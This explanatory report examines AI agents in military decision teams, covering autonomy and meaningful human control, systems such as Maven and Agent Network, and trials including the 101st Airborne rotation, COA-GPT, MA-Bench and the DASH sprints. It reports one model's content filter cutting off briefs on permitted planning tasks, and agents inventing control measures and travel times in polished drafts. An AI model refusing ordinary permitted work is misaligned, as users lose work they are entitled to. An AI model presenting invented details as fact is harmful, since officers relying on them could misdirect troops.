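# Human–machine teaming in defence: what AI agents do to the expertise and autonomy of military decision teams

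## What is a mixed team of officers and AI agents?

Human–machine teaming is the military term for people and AI systems working together on one task. In a headquarters, that task is usually a decision, such as where to send a brigade, which targets to strike first or how much fuel to hold back. Officers have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Newer software carries out several steps of it without a person directing each one, and armed forces have begun to use it alongside the officers who analyse information, write plans and advise commanders.

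In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, military planners and AI software each had to work out ways of carrying out an operation within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces available. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, the software took less than a minute and its solutions scored 97 percent for viability, while the planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. The trial lasted only two weeks and the vendor had cleaned up the data and spreadsheets beforehand, so the figures are weak evidence of how the two would compare in a headquarters in the field. One operator called the software's output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to finish it.

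The officers in that scene were doing the work of a staff, the group that gathers information, prepares plans and writes orders for a commander. No commander can take in everything that a decision depends on, so each section of the staff (intelligence, operations, logistics and so on) covers its own area and condenses what it learns into a judgement the commander can use. The planners and the software produced courses of action, which are alternative plans for carrying out a mission, prepared so that the staff can compare them.

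A decision-support system is software that gives people information or recommendations, which they may accept or reject. Examples include a digital map of friendly units and a program that proposes targets. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a given goal through several steps, using tools and data, without a human prompt for each step. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, divides an agent into a model, which is a large set of learned numbers, and the "scaffolding" around it, which consists of tools, a memory and a planning loop. The planning loop is the main difference between an agent and a chatbot. A chatbot asked about the roads in a valley answers and stops. An agent told to find three routes for a fuel convoy can search a map database, check the bridges, discard a route that fails and keep looking until it has three. Some decision-support systems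 contain agents, but many do not.

A mixed team, finally, is one or more officers and one or more AI agents working on the same decision.

### The seven planning steps

The US Army has a standard method for turning a higher headquarters' order into its own order, the military decision-making process. It has seven steps:

1. **Receipt of mission.** The order arrives, the staff collects its maps and data, and the commander gives first guidance.
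2. **Mission analysis.** The staff works out what the order requires and what the enemy, the ground and its own forces allow.
3. **Course of action development.** The staff drafts several possible plans.
4. **Course of action analysis.** The staff plays each plan through against likely enemy reactions, which soldiers call wargaming.
5. **Course of action comparison.** The staff weighs the plans against one another by agreed criteria.
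6. **Course of action approval.** The commander picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. **Orders production, dissemination and transition.** The staff writes the order, issues it and hands over to the people who will run the operation.

The task at Nellis corresponds to step 3. The commander formally chooses a plan only at step 6, after the staff or its software has determined the options.

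### Two kinds of autonomy

Writers on this subject use "autonomy" to mean two things. Machine autonomy is how much an agent may do before a human must approve. Human autonomy is an officer's real ability to form a judgement, choose otherwise and answer for the choice. The common phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe only machine autonomy. A human in the loop approves each action, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene.

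The practice of Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the US Army's networks, suggests that an agent can gain control without the officer losing it. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) describes a task force there that has been building agents since April 2026 for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. Every agent has the same work role as a human, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). In October the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that a human was still in the loop for all of the work.

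Suppose the board now lets one agent sort network records on its own. Machine autonomy rises, because nobody approves the individual steps. The officer who receives the result can still open the records, dispute the finding and choose a different response, so her autonomy need not fall. She may also have more time to do these things, as Eubank claims that an agent can finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. But she must be able to check the result, and six months' worth of analysis is a lot to check. Machine and human autonomy can also both be low, as when an agent may do nothing without approval but gives a tired officer one option and half a minute to accept it.

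*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines autonomy as independent function and specifies from whom the agent is independent and for what task. A spacecraft part that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that one purpose, and a soldier who acts only on an order has low autonomy for that action. The chapter also reports five conditions that a NATO working group set for meaningful human control. These don't include the number of approvals a human gives, but require that the human has freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave.

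Other researchers also treat machine autonomy and human involvement as separate scales. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) rate teams of humans and autonomous agents "high" on both, but rate autonomous systems high on autonomy and low on human involvement. These ratings classify concepts and do not measure real teams, so whether an actual headquarters can keep both high is an empirical question.

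### Teammate or tool?

Calling the arrangement a team is controversial. The National Academies define a team as a group with a common goal, assigned roles and members who depend on one another to reach that goal. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but these are not teammates, because they have no capabilities of their own that mesh with the soldier's. Several officers who report separately to a superior and receive separate orders are not a team in this sense either. Nor, presumably, is an officer who queries ten agents one by one and combines the answers himself. To belong to a team, an AI system must be capable of interdependent work and have some autonomy in doing it. The National Academies also note that, in studies of tactical teams in training, the most successful teams communicated clearly and showed initiative by starting additional tasks when the situation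 called for them.

By these criteria, the Nellis software was closer to a tool, because it received a prepared problem and returned options. An agent at Army Cyber Command comes closer to a teammate. It has a role and a daily check-in with the human team, and it is retrained when its work falls short.

The obvious objection is that a program cannot be held accountable for what it does, because it has nothing to lose. An officer whose negligence ruins a plan can lose her post or face a court, and her colleagues can rely on her partly because she knows this. Nichols wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, but he accepts that ordering a person into a position brings accountability, while ordering an agent into one does not. He concludes that the commander must own every authority and every risk. His experience comes from running agents at home as a hobby, so this is an argument and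 not a finding, but his concession matters because he is an enthusiast.

The committee's reply is that "team" describes how work fits together. It does not make the members equal in responsibility or authority. Armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals that answer for nothing, and a search party still plans around what its dog can do. I find no real conflict here

The committee holds humans legally and morally accountable and wants a human in charge of the team.

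Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whom the committee discusses at length, raises a harder, practical objection. He fears that the word "teammate" will mislead users about what the software can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which keep the human's control in view. The committee answers that the team idea gives designers something to aim at, but admits that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of it. Agents have improved greatly since then, but unevenly. Nichols cites test results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task. Officers would find it very hard to plan around a human colleague with that record. It would take experiments to find out whether the label itself makes officers trust software too much.

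### Where such systems are in use

The table shows each system's status at the end of 2026. "Fielded" means that staffs use the system in their ordinary work. "On trial" means that development and testing continue with real users. "Announced" means that a government has bought, ordered or promised the system, but there is no good evidence of regular use.

| System | User | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
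| GenAI.mil | US, all services | Portal to commercial AI models; users can build agents | Fielded |
| Maven Smart System | US, all services | Combines intelligence data and proposes targets | Fielded |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | US Army | Network analysis, defence and attack | On trial |
| Agent Network | US regional commands | Agents scan intelligence and offer options | On trial |
| Thunderforge | US regional commands | Agents for planning and simulation | On trial |
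| Maven, NATO version | NATO | As the US system | Announced (bought 2025) |
| Digital targeting web | United Kingdom | Links sensors, commanders and weapons | Announced (for 2027) |
| Delta | Ukraine | Shared picture of the battlefield | Fielded |
| Lavender | Israel | Flags people as suspected Hamas members | Fielded |
| AI decision support | China | Support for commanders and staffs | Announced (procurement) |

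The United States has by far the largest documented programme. Its Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) opened the GenAI.mil portal in December 2025. By September 2026, some 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). The headline figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, exceeds that total, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

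Counts of agents need even more care. Harper mentions that personnel had created 100,000 agents by earlier in the year, whereas Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that 60,000 had been deployed. The examples in Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) are agents that look up the US Code or give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Many of these may be closer to reference works with a chat interface than to agents in the strict sense. Others do more. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports on an agent that a Pentagon task force built at Fort Campbell alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The task force leader says it cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

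Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone video. Palantir has since turned it into a platform that draws on more than 150 data sources, marks possible targets on a screen and recommends a weapon for each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. It is mainly a decision-support system, and US forces have used it for targeting in the war with Iran. In March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered that it become a program of record, a permanent programme with stable funding, as Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reported from Reuters. An official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps extended access from selected units to all its commands, including the reserves,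 according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

Agent Network is the American project that most closely fits the idea of a mixed team. The Department of War launched it in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", without selecting or striking targets themselves. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting. The launch does not necessarily mean that the agents have been fielded. The January strategy that created the project calls it "development and experimentation", according to the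 law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and the department speaks of testing throughout development and fielding.

Outsiders have doubts about what the agents can do. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, the fragment of text it handles at one time. He says it will therefore make errors on tasks that need more computation. His argument is weaker against an agent that hands the fuel calculation to a separate program than against a model working alone, though the agent still has to choose the right program and give it the right numbers. A defence intelligence official told the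 same outlet that keeping track of how every agent performs is already a major challenge.

Most of the detail about Thunderforge, a planning project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, comes from Scale AI, the company that builds it. In January 2026, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, by two Scale AI staff (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), described the agents mainly in the future tense, as tools that "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight and test courses of action. By October, the news summary *Media Monitor* (2026) described the technology as deployed across the Pacific and European commands, but the item it summarised was promoting a Scale AI e-book. When a vendor calls a system "deployed", its users can be anything from a pilot group to a whole headquarters.

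Outside the United States the evidence is thinner. NATO acquired its version of Maven in March 2025, but the purchase doesn't show how many of its staffs rely on it. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised the digital targeting web for 2027. Peter Layton's 2025 RUSI commentary, *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, describes Ukraine's Delta as increasingly widely used from 2023 and Israel's Lavender as used in Gaza, though it presents the Lavender account as second-hand ("apparently", "reportedly"). Layton treats both as decision-support systems, and neither needs to be an agent in the strict sense to fit his description. On China, War on the Rocks points to procurement documents that present AI decision support partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. These documents are evidence of what the People's Liberation Army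 wants to buy and why, but not of what its staffs use.

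## Which parts of staff work do agents take over?

So far, agents have mostly taken over the reading and writing that go with making a decision. They pull tasks and deadlines out of long orders, condense reports and put finished plans into the format the Army requires. Officers who have worked with them disagree about whether agents should also draft the plans.

Officers who are free to choose tend to use a language model early in planning. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises in which the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students access to one. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that students used it most during mission analysis. They also used it more when an exercise put them in a job outside their specialty. One artillery officer was much keener to consult it when he had to plan supplies, because he expected it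 to know the basics of supply planning better than the fine points of artillery. Students often asked each other instead. The few who kept using the model in later steps reported better answers, though they may have been more skilled users to begin with.

### A staff of four agents

An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College went further and gave agents all of mission analysis. The college had already tried language models in wargaming (*Accelerating Decision-Making*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Thad Weist, a tactics instructor, and Skyler Kepley, a student with a master's degree in data science, describe the experiment in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did the analysis by the usual method while two others built agents to do it, and each team had to produce a briefing for the commander.

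The two students used Palantir's Vantage platform, which turned the documents into structured records. An agent could then look up a passage without holding every page in its working memory. The students first considered one agent for each of the Army's warfighting functions (broad areas such as intelligence, artillery fire and supply), but settled on three and later added a fourth.

| Agent | What it could read | What it produced |
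|---|---|---|
| Overall Agent | All scenario documents, Army manuals, the commander's guidance | An assessment for each warfighting function; facts, assumptions, constraints, shortages, tasks and risks |
| Intelligence agent | The base order, its intelligence annex, intelligence doctrine | Analysis of the terrain and the enemy, a list of valuable targets, gaps in knowledge, a plan for collecting information |
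| Combined Agent | The outputs of the Overall and intelligence agents | Timeline, problem statement, mission statement, criteria for comparing courses of action |
| Brief Agent | Only what the other agents had produced | The slides |

This arrangement copies the structure of a headquarters. The intelligence agent had a short reading list so that it would behave like a specialist, and the Combined Agent did the job of an executive officer, who pulls the sections' work together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the agents' instructions, while the agents ran on GPT-4.1 or its equivalent. Weist and Kepley don't specify whether the software passed each output along automatically or a student started every agent by hand. If a student started them, the system was closer to a series of chatbots than to agents in the strict sense.

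The finished brief lacked a risk assessment, which the authors attribute to the agents' instructions. They don't identify the agent at fault, but covering risks was the Overall Agent's job. If its instructions don't explain how to assess risk, it writes little or nothing on the subject, and the Combined Agent has nothing to merge under that heading. The Brief Agent never had the order, so it can't check what is missing and makes slides on everything else. A human officer assembling the same brief has probably read the order and may well ask where the risks are. For someone who reviews only the slides, a missing section is harder to notice than a wrong number.

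Newer models also fail at this task mainly by leaving things out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on writing mission analysis briefs for ten invented crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents. Another model marked the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62 percent of them. Across all the models, about 60 percent of the failures were outright omissions and fewer than 2 percent were wrong or unsupported statements, though more than a quarter were not classified. A limit of 3,000 words per brief may explain some of the omissions.

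No human staff took the test, so a good team of majors might score higher or lower than 62 percent. Four experienced planners who marked a sample agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that some requirements are matters of opinion. Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge. The study tested each model alone with a single prompt, and a chain of agents might catch more or might lose more at each hand-off. In the tests, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief on one of the ten crises mid-sentence, and four of five on another.

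At the Staff College, the 14 students took about 5 hours, although the parts that Weist and Kepley list add up to 5.5 (4.5 hours of analysis and half an hour each for slides and rehearsal). The two students with agents took 2 hours, an hour to set the agents up and an hour to generate the products. That is 70 person-hours (14 × 5) against 4 (2 × 2), a reduction of about 94 percent.

That figure probably overstates how much work the agents save. Fourteen people in a room rarely all work at once, and the two hours include no rehearsal and no separate time for checking the output against the order. A thorough check would require somebody to read the order, which is much of the work the agents were supposed to save.

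The authors rated the agents' brief 60 percent equivalent in quality to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on visuals. The agents could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words but could not draw them on a map, so the intelligence section scored only 30 percent. If the ratings are simple averages, the visual slides must have made up at least a third of the brief, because even a score of zero on a smaller share would not lower the average from 90 percent to 60.

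A bigger problem is that the 60 percent score measures how closely the agents' work resembled the students' work, not how good it was. Weist and Kepley name no outside judges, so the scores appear to be their own, and 100 percent on their scale means an exact match with the human product. They considered the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students' versions, but those improvements would lower the agents' score because they are differences. An agent that repeated a student's mistake would score higher than one that corrected it. To find out which brief was better, judges would have to score both against a common standard without knowing who or what wrote them.

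### A brigade staff under pressure

The Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, is closer to war than a classroom is, because visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force there and deadlines matter more. The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took AI tools to the centre in April 2026. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, wrote an account for West Point's Modern War Institute. *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) is a transcript of a press call with the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell. All four were judging their own work, and they had no second brigade without AI to compare theirs with.

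Each staff section had built its own bot by feeding doctrine and the brigade's formats into a language model. The intelligence section's bot processed more than 25,000 drone reports in ten days, an average of over 100 an hour.

The captains found AI most valuable in five parts of staff work. When an order came down from division, a tool listed its tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. The brigade could then send its battalions a warning order, the early notice that lets them start preparing, within an hour according to the captains, or in under half an hour according to Bell. During mission analysis, another tool produced a structured draft for the staff to correct, so the operations officer started from a working document instead of a folder of marked-up notes.

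The use they consider most important came after the officers had settled on a plan. The lead plans officer talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes, with the intelligence and artillery officers adding details, while transcription software recorded the discussion. Thirty minutes later, a model had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order, in the correct format.

The fourth use was to produce the documents that follow from a plan, such as timelines and tables that synchronise the units' actions, and to keep them consistent whenever the plan changed. In the fifth, the executive officer used a tool to generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

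Over the rotation the staff issued three complete brigade orders, each in about 23 hours. Army headquarters are supposed to use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to subordinate units, so a 23-hour order meets the rule when planning starts at least 69 hours before the operation. Bell said that brigades at Fort Polk usually publish their defensive order at about the time the enemy's scouts appear, while his battalions had theirs 72 hours ahead. The staff spent some of the time it saved on wargaming, a little over four hours on average. The captains believe they were much faster than most brigades but give no figures for the others.

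The air assault brigade's officers built their courses of action by hand. The plans officer worked at the map with the commander and the operations officer, and nobody asked an AI model for options. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) pointed out that this was unusual because many enthusiasts regard drafting options as one of AI's main military uses.

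Bell and the captains defend it for different reasons. Bell told reporters that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. The captains argue from doctrine that at this step a headquarters decides where to concentrate its forces and what risks to run, and that such choices belong to the commander.

Bell's reason would no longer apply if a later model, or an agent that calls on terrain software, could handle slopes and lines of sight, but the captains' reason would still apply however much the technology improved. Both exclude AI from the commander's intent, the statement of what an operation is for. Bell also limited the language models mainly to the staff, "where we could control it", according to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026).

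Human control was necessary because the tools made serious mistakes in polished prose. The captains report wrong unit designations and invented control measures, the named lines and points that units use to coordinate. Some drafts inverted phase lines, which mark the stages of an advance on the map, and some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. A battalion following such an order could have fired on friendly troops or missed a link-up. The section chiefs caught these errors because they treated every draft as unchecked, and the captains want each type of document to have a named validator. Their account can't show how many errors went unnoticed. The brigade used the tools in a connected, unclassified setting, so they weren't tested under jamming or on classified networks.

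### Software that drafts the plan

COA-GPT, an experimental system from the Army Research Laboratory, does the job that the brigade kept for its officers. The original version, described in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The user enters the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of all friendly and enemy units with their positions. The model also receives excerpts from doctrine on forms of attack and defence. Within seconds it returns several courses of action, each with a name, a short explanation and an order for every unit, and the software draws the movements on a map. The user picks one and comments in plain English, and the model revises it until the user approves. This version simulates the plan and reports a score and losses only after approval, so the user comments before seeing how the plan performs.

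The researchers tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The score was

10 × (units advancing over a bridge + enemy units destroyed − retreats over a bridge − friendly units lost).

Goecks and Waytowich simulated five plans from each version of COA-GPT, ten times each. The best version scored on average 3.4 percent below a human expert, and the text-only version beat the older AI methods on average even without human comments. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the human or the other programs did. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this is because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while its competitors controlled their units throughout.

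There are two reasons not to read much into the near-tie with the expert. The enemy hardly reacted, as nearly all of its units went to fixed positions and fired at whatever came into range, whereas a real enemy would move its guns. Much of the planning also came from the human feedback, which was the same two scripted sentences for every plan. The second sentence already contained most of a course of action, since it told the model to send only the scouts to a certain bridge and to split everything else, apart from the aircraft, into two groups heading for the enemy artillery. The higher scores after feedback show that the model could carry out an officer's idea, which is useful, but they are poor evidence that it could produce good ideas of its own.

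The formula also contains a judgement, that one friendly unit lost exactly cancels one enemy unit destroyed. A commander with no reserves would refuse that exchange, while one who had to hold a bridge by dawn might accept a much worse one. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian major, takes COA-GPT as his main case and warns against trusting plans just because they score well. He cites the American body count in Vietnam, which units inflated to please their superiors. In a later study, only 2 percent of American commanders considered it an effective measure. The parallel is loose, since a simulator has no superiors to please, but someone still has to decide what the simulator counts, and that person may be a programmer who has never met the commander.

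According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT was part of the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in July 2026, and leaders can now direct its agents by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory promises to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its announcement contains no results. In 2024, only the first draft took seconds, and a final plan took a few minutes once a commander had commented on the draft. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes another design for this kind of system.

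### Does the line between clerical work and judgement hold?

The captains of the 101st base their division of labour on an Army rule that the commander drives planning and the staff supports it. Under their division, agents may help with the supporting work, and people keep the judgement. But the rule separates the commander's work from the staff's, and much of the staff's work also requires judgement. The captains' own list of supporting work, for example, includes comparing options.

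The same difficulty arises in mission analysis, the step that almost everyone is willing to share with AI. The brigade's tool listed implied tasks as well as specified ones. An implied task must be inferred because the order doesn't mention it but the mission requires it, such as clearing a road before the fuel trucks can use it. Models are weakest at inference. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that models met 58 percent of requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when the answer was a planning judgement that no document contained. The models did well at listing constraints (72 percent) and badly at working out what the commander still needed to know before deciding (31 percent). An officer who hands over all of mission analysis as one clerical job therefore gives the models the work they do badly along with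 the work they do well.

Much of a staff's knowledge of a problem comes from doing the analysis, so an officer who hasn't done it may be bad at checking an agent's draft. In a Breaking Defense article (2023), experts from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argued that checking a draft takes a person much less time than writing one. This is plausible for an officer who already knows the problem.

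Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026) that slow manual work used to force planners to dwell on hard issues. A model produces a balanced, well-organised plan at once, and its structure can hide unresolved priorities. For example, a plan that gives equal weight to five objectives might read well but not specify which one to give up when fuel runs short. Denzel has seen staffs treat coherent recommendations like this as decisions.

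Weist and Kepley raise much the same objection to their own experiment in Small Wars Journal. They concede that arguments within a human staff expose trade-offs that fluent text may conceal. They reply that human checking and proper training deal with this danger, and that officers freed from routine synthesis will improve their higher skills. Their experiment didn't test any of this, and a single exercise could not have shown whether officers lose skills through lack of practice.

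The captains have a better answer. In their experience, officers do their tactical thinking aloud, by describing a plan and interrupting and correcting one another. They find that writing it up afterwards mostly takes up time and distorts what the commander meant. Their brigade kept the conversation and had agents do the writing up. At the Staff College, the agents replaced the conversation as well. Fourteen students worked on the problem themselves in the human version, whereas the agent version had two, who spent half their time setting up software. Both methods count as "drafting by AI", but Denzel's warning applies much more strongly to the college's.

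The concern still partly applies to the brigade, because writing can expose gaps that talking misses. A planner filling in a timetable may discover that two battalions need the same road at the same hour, whereas a model may simply enter a plausible time. The brigade's tools did produce plausible details of this kind when they gave wrong travel times and invented control measures.

Denzel's own team, on the other hand, learned a good deal from drafts it hadn't written. It asked models for several descriptions of US Forces Japan's purpose. Each was neat but flawed, usually because it favoured one of the command's roles over the others. The planners concluded that no single description would work and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles. They reached that conclusion by looking for flaws in the drafts, which requires people who know the subject well enough to recognise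 them.

Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, reject this division of work altogether. They want agents to take an active part in designing operations, because human planners oversimplify complex situations and follow a fixed sequence of steps while the enemy adapts. Their argument is theoretical, and the MA-Bench results count against it for now, since models did worst at the kind of inference needed for design. But neither they nor their opponents have measured how much an officer's understanding depends on writing the plan. The Army Research Laboratory intends to study how generative AI changes the duties of planning staffs. It could give two staffs the same problem and have one write its own plan while the other corrects an agent's, then switch off the software, change the enemy's position and compare how well each staff replans.

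## Do mixed teams plan better than officers or agents alone?

A mixed team shows complementarity when it does better than both its people alone and its agents alone. As a formula, this is

T > max(H, A)

where T is the team's score, H is what the officers would score without the agent, A is what the agent would score without the officers, and max(H, A) is the larger of the two. Beating the officers alone is much easier, since a good agent can bring that about even if the officers add nothing.

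Suppose a staff has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain bridge will carry a tank. The agent is right in 85 cases. The officers accept its answer in 80 cases and override it in the other 20. In 12 of those 20 the agent was right, so the override replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the remaining 8 the agent was wrong and the officers are right. The team scores

85 − 12 + 8 = 81

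which is worse than the agent alone. If the officers would have scored 70 by themselves, the team still beats them by 11 points, and a trial that compared only staffs with and without the agent would look like a success.

The officers in this example are fairly good reviewers. They correct more than half of the agent's errors (8 of 15) and wrongly change about one in seven of its correct answers (12 of 85). They still lower the overall score because the agent gives far more correct answers than wrong ones. Officers with the same two rates would raise the score of an agent that was right 60 times in 100 to about 73, but would lower the score of one that was right 95 times to about 84. They would make no difference to the score of an agent that was right about 79 times.

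The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are in war. Stopping one order to fire on friendly troops can outweigh many needless corrections. The officers' overrides were worthwhile if the average error they caught would have done more than 1.5 times as much damage as the average error they introduced (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5).

### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force ran three trials in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The third is the Nellis trial in which software beat human planners on both speed and viability. The squadron that runs the trials belongs to Nellis Air Force Base but holds them in unclassified offices in downtown Las Vegas, where companies can take part more easily.

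DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the usual design. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, work through a simulated scenario with their normal tools. Programmers from several companies and the squadron watch them, spend two weeks writing software to help them, and try it out in similar scenarios. The battle managers suggest improvements as they go, so they help shape the tools they test.

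DASH 1, in April 2025, concerned which actions were possible, permitted and desirable in a given situation, such as striking an enemy unit or refuelling a friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the tools as agents. According to the programme's leader, quoted in Henley's official article *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the mixed teams decided seven times faster than the people had alone. The software found three times as many valid solutions as the people, with about the same error rate. Every crew worked first without the tools and then with them, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed, though hardly all of it.

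DASH 2, in July, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the software, on speed, quantity and quality. But the figures officials published describe the software. It answered in under ten seconds, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

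Even the size of the gain in speed is uncertain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude, a member of his team, said that the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff wrote three in about 16 minutes. That is a 400-fold difference per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

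Claude added that some of the machine plans would not have worked and that their errors were subtle. He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*: the software could pair a target with a weapon that has an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A reviewer who doesn't know that sensor would see nothing wrong with the plan. The Air Force was partly responsible for some of the errors. People consider the weather without being prompted, but the squadron's commander told DefenseScoop that some of the software's wrong answers arose when the Air Force had supplied no weather data.

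Ohlund said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 invalid ones. The tools ranked their solutions, so nobody would have to read them all, but a ranking helps only if the invalid ones end up near the bottom.

DASH 3, held in September, required complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. American, Canadian and British personnel took part, along with six company teams and one team from the squadron. According to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool alone scored 97 percent for viability, whereas human plans in general scored 48 percent.

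Henley gives no viability scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gave caveats beyond the vendor's preparation of the data. The problems were deliberately outside the operators' normal training (one was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship), and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand and an hour to use them, under deliberate pressure.

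In the Air Force's defence, the software had to work from the same documents as the people, and staffs in real wars also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. The trial is reasonable evidence that good software handles a lot of new information better than tired people do, but much weaker evidence about experienced planners doing familiar work.

The trial tested one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If software got each step right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The organisers introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the trial may not have tested the kind of mistake Claude described in DASH 2.

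| Trial | People alone | Software | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1: possible actions | Baseline for comparison | Three times the valid solutions, similar error rate | Seven times faster; no quality score published |
| DASH 2: choice of weapon | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, accuracy "on par" | Compared with people alone; no score published |
| DASH 3: courses of action | 48% viable, about 19 minutes | 97% viable, under a minute (best tool) | No score published |

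The published results of these trials never compare a mixed team's plans with both those made by people alone and those made by machines alone. To show complementarity in DASH 3, a mixed team would have had to beat the machine's score of 97 percent. People whose own plans failed more than half the time would have had to find the machine's three bad plans in every hundred and leave the other 97 unchanged.

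Officers may contribute in ways that a viability score doesn't measure. A viable plan can still be poor because it uses too much fuel or gives up a position the commander needs next week. The best tool left almost no room for improvement on viability, but choosing well among several viable plans might matter more than producing another one.

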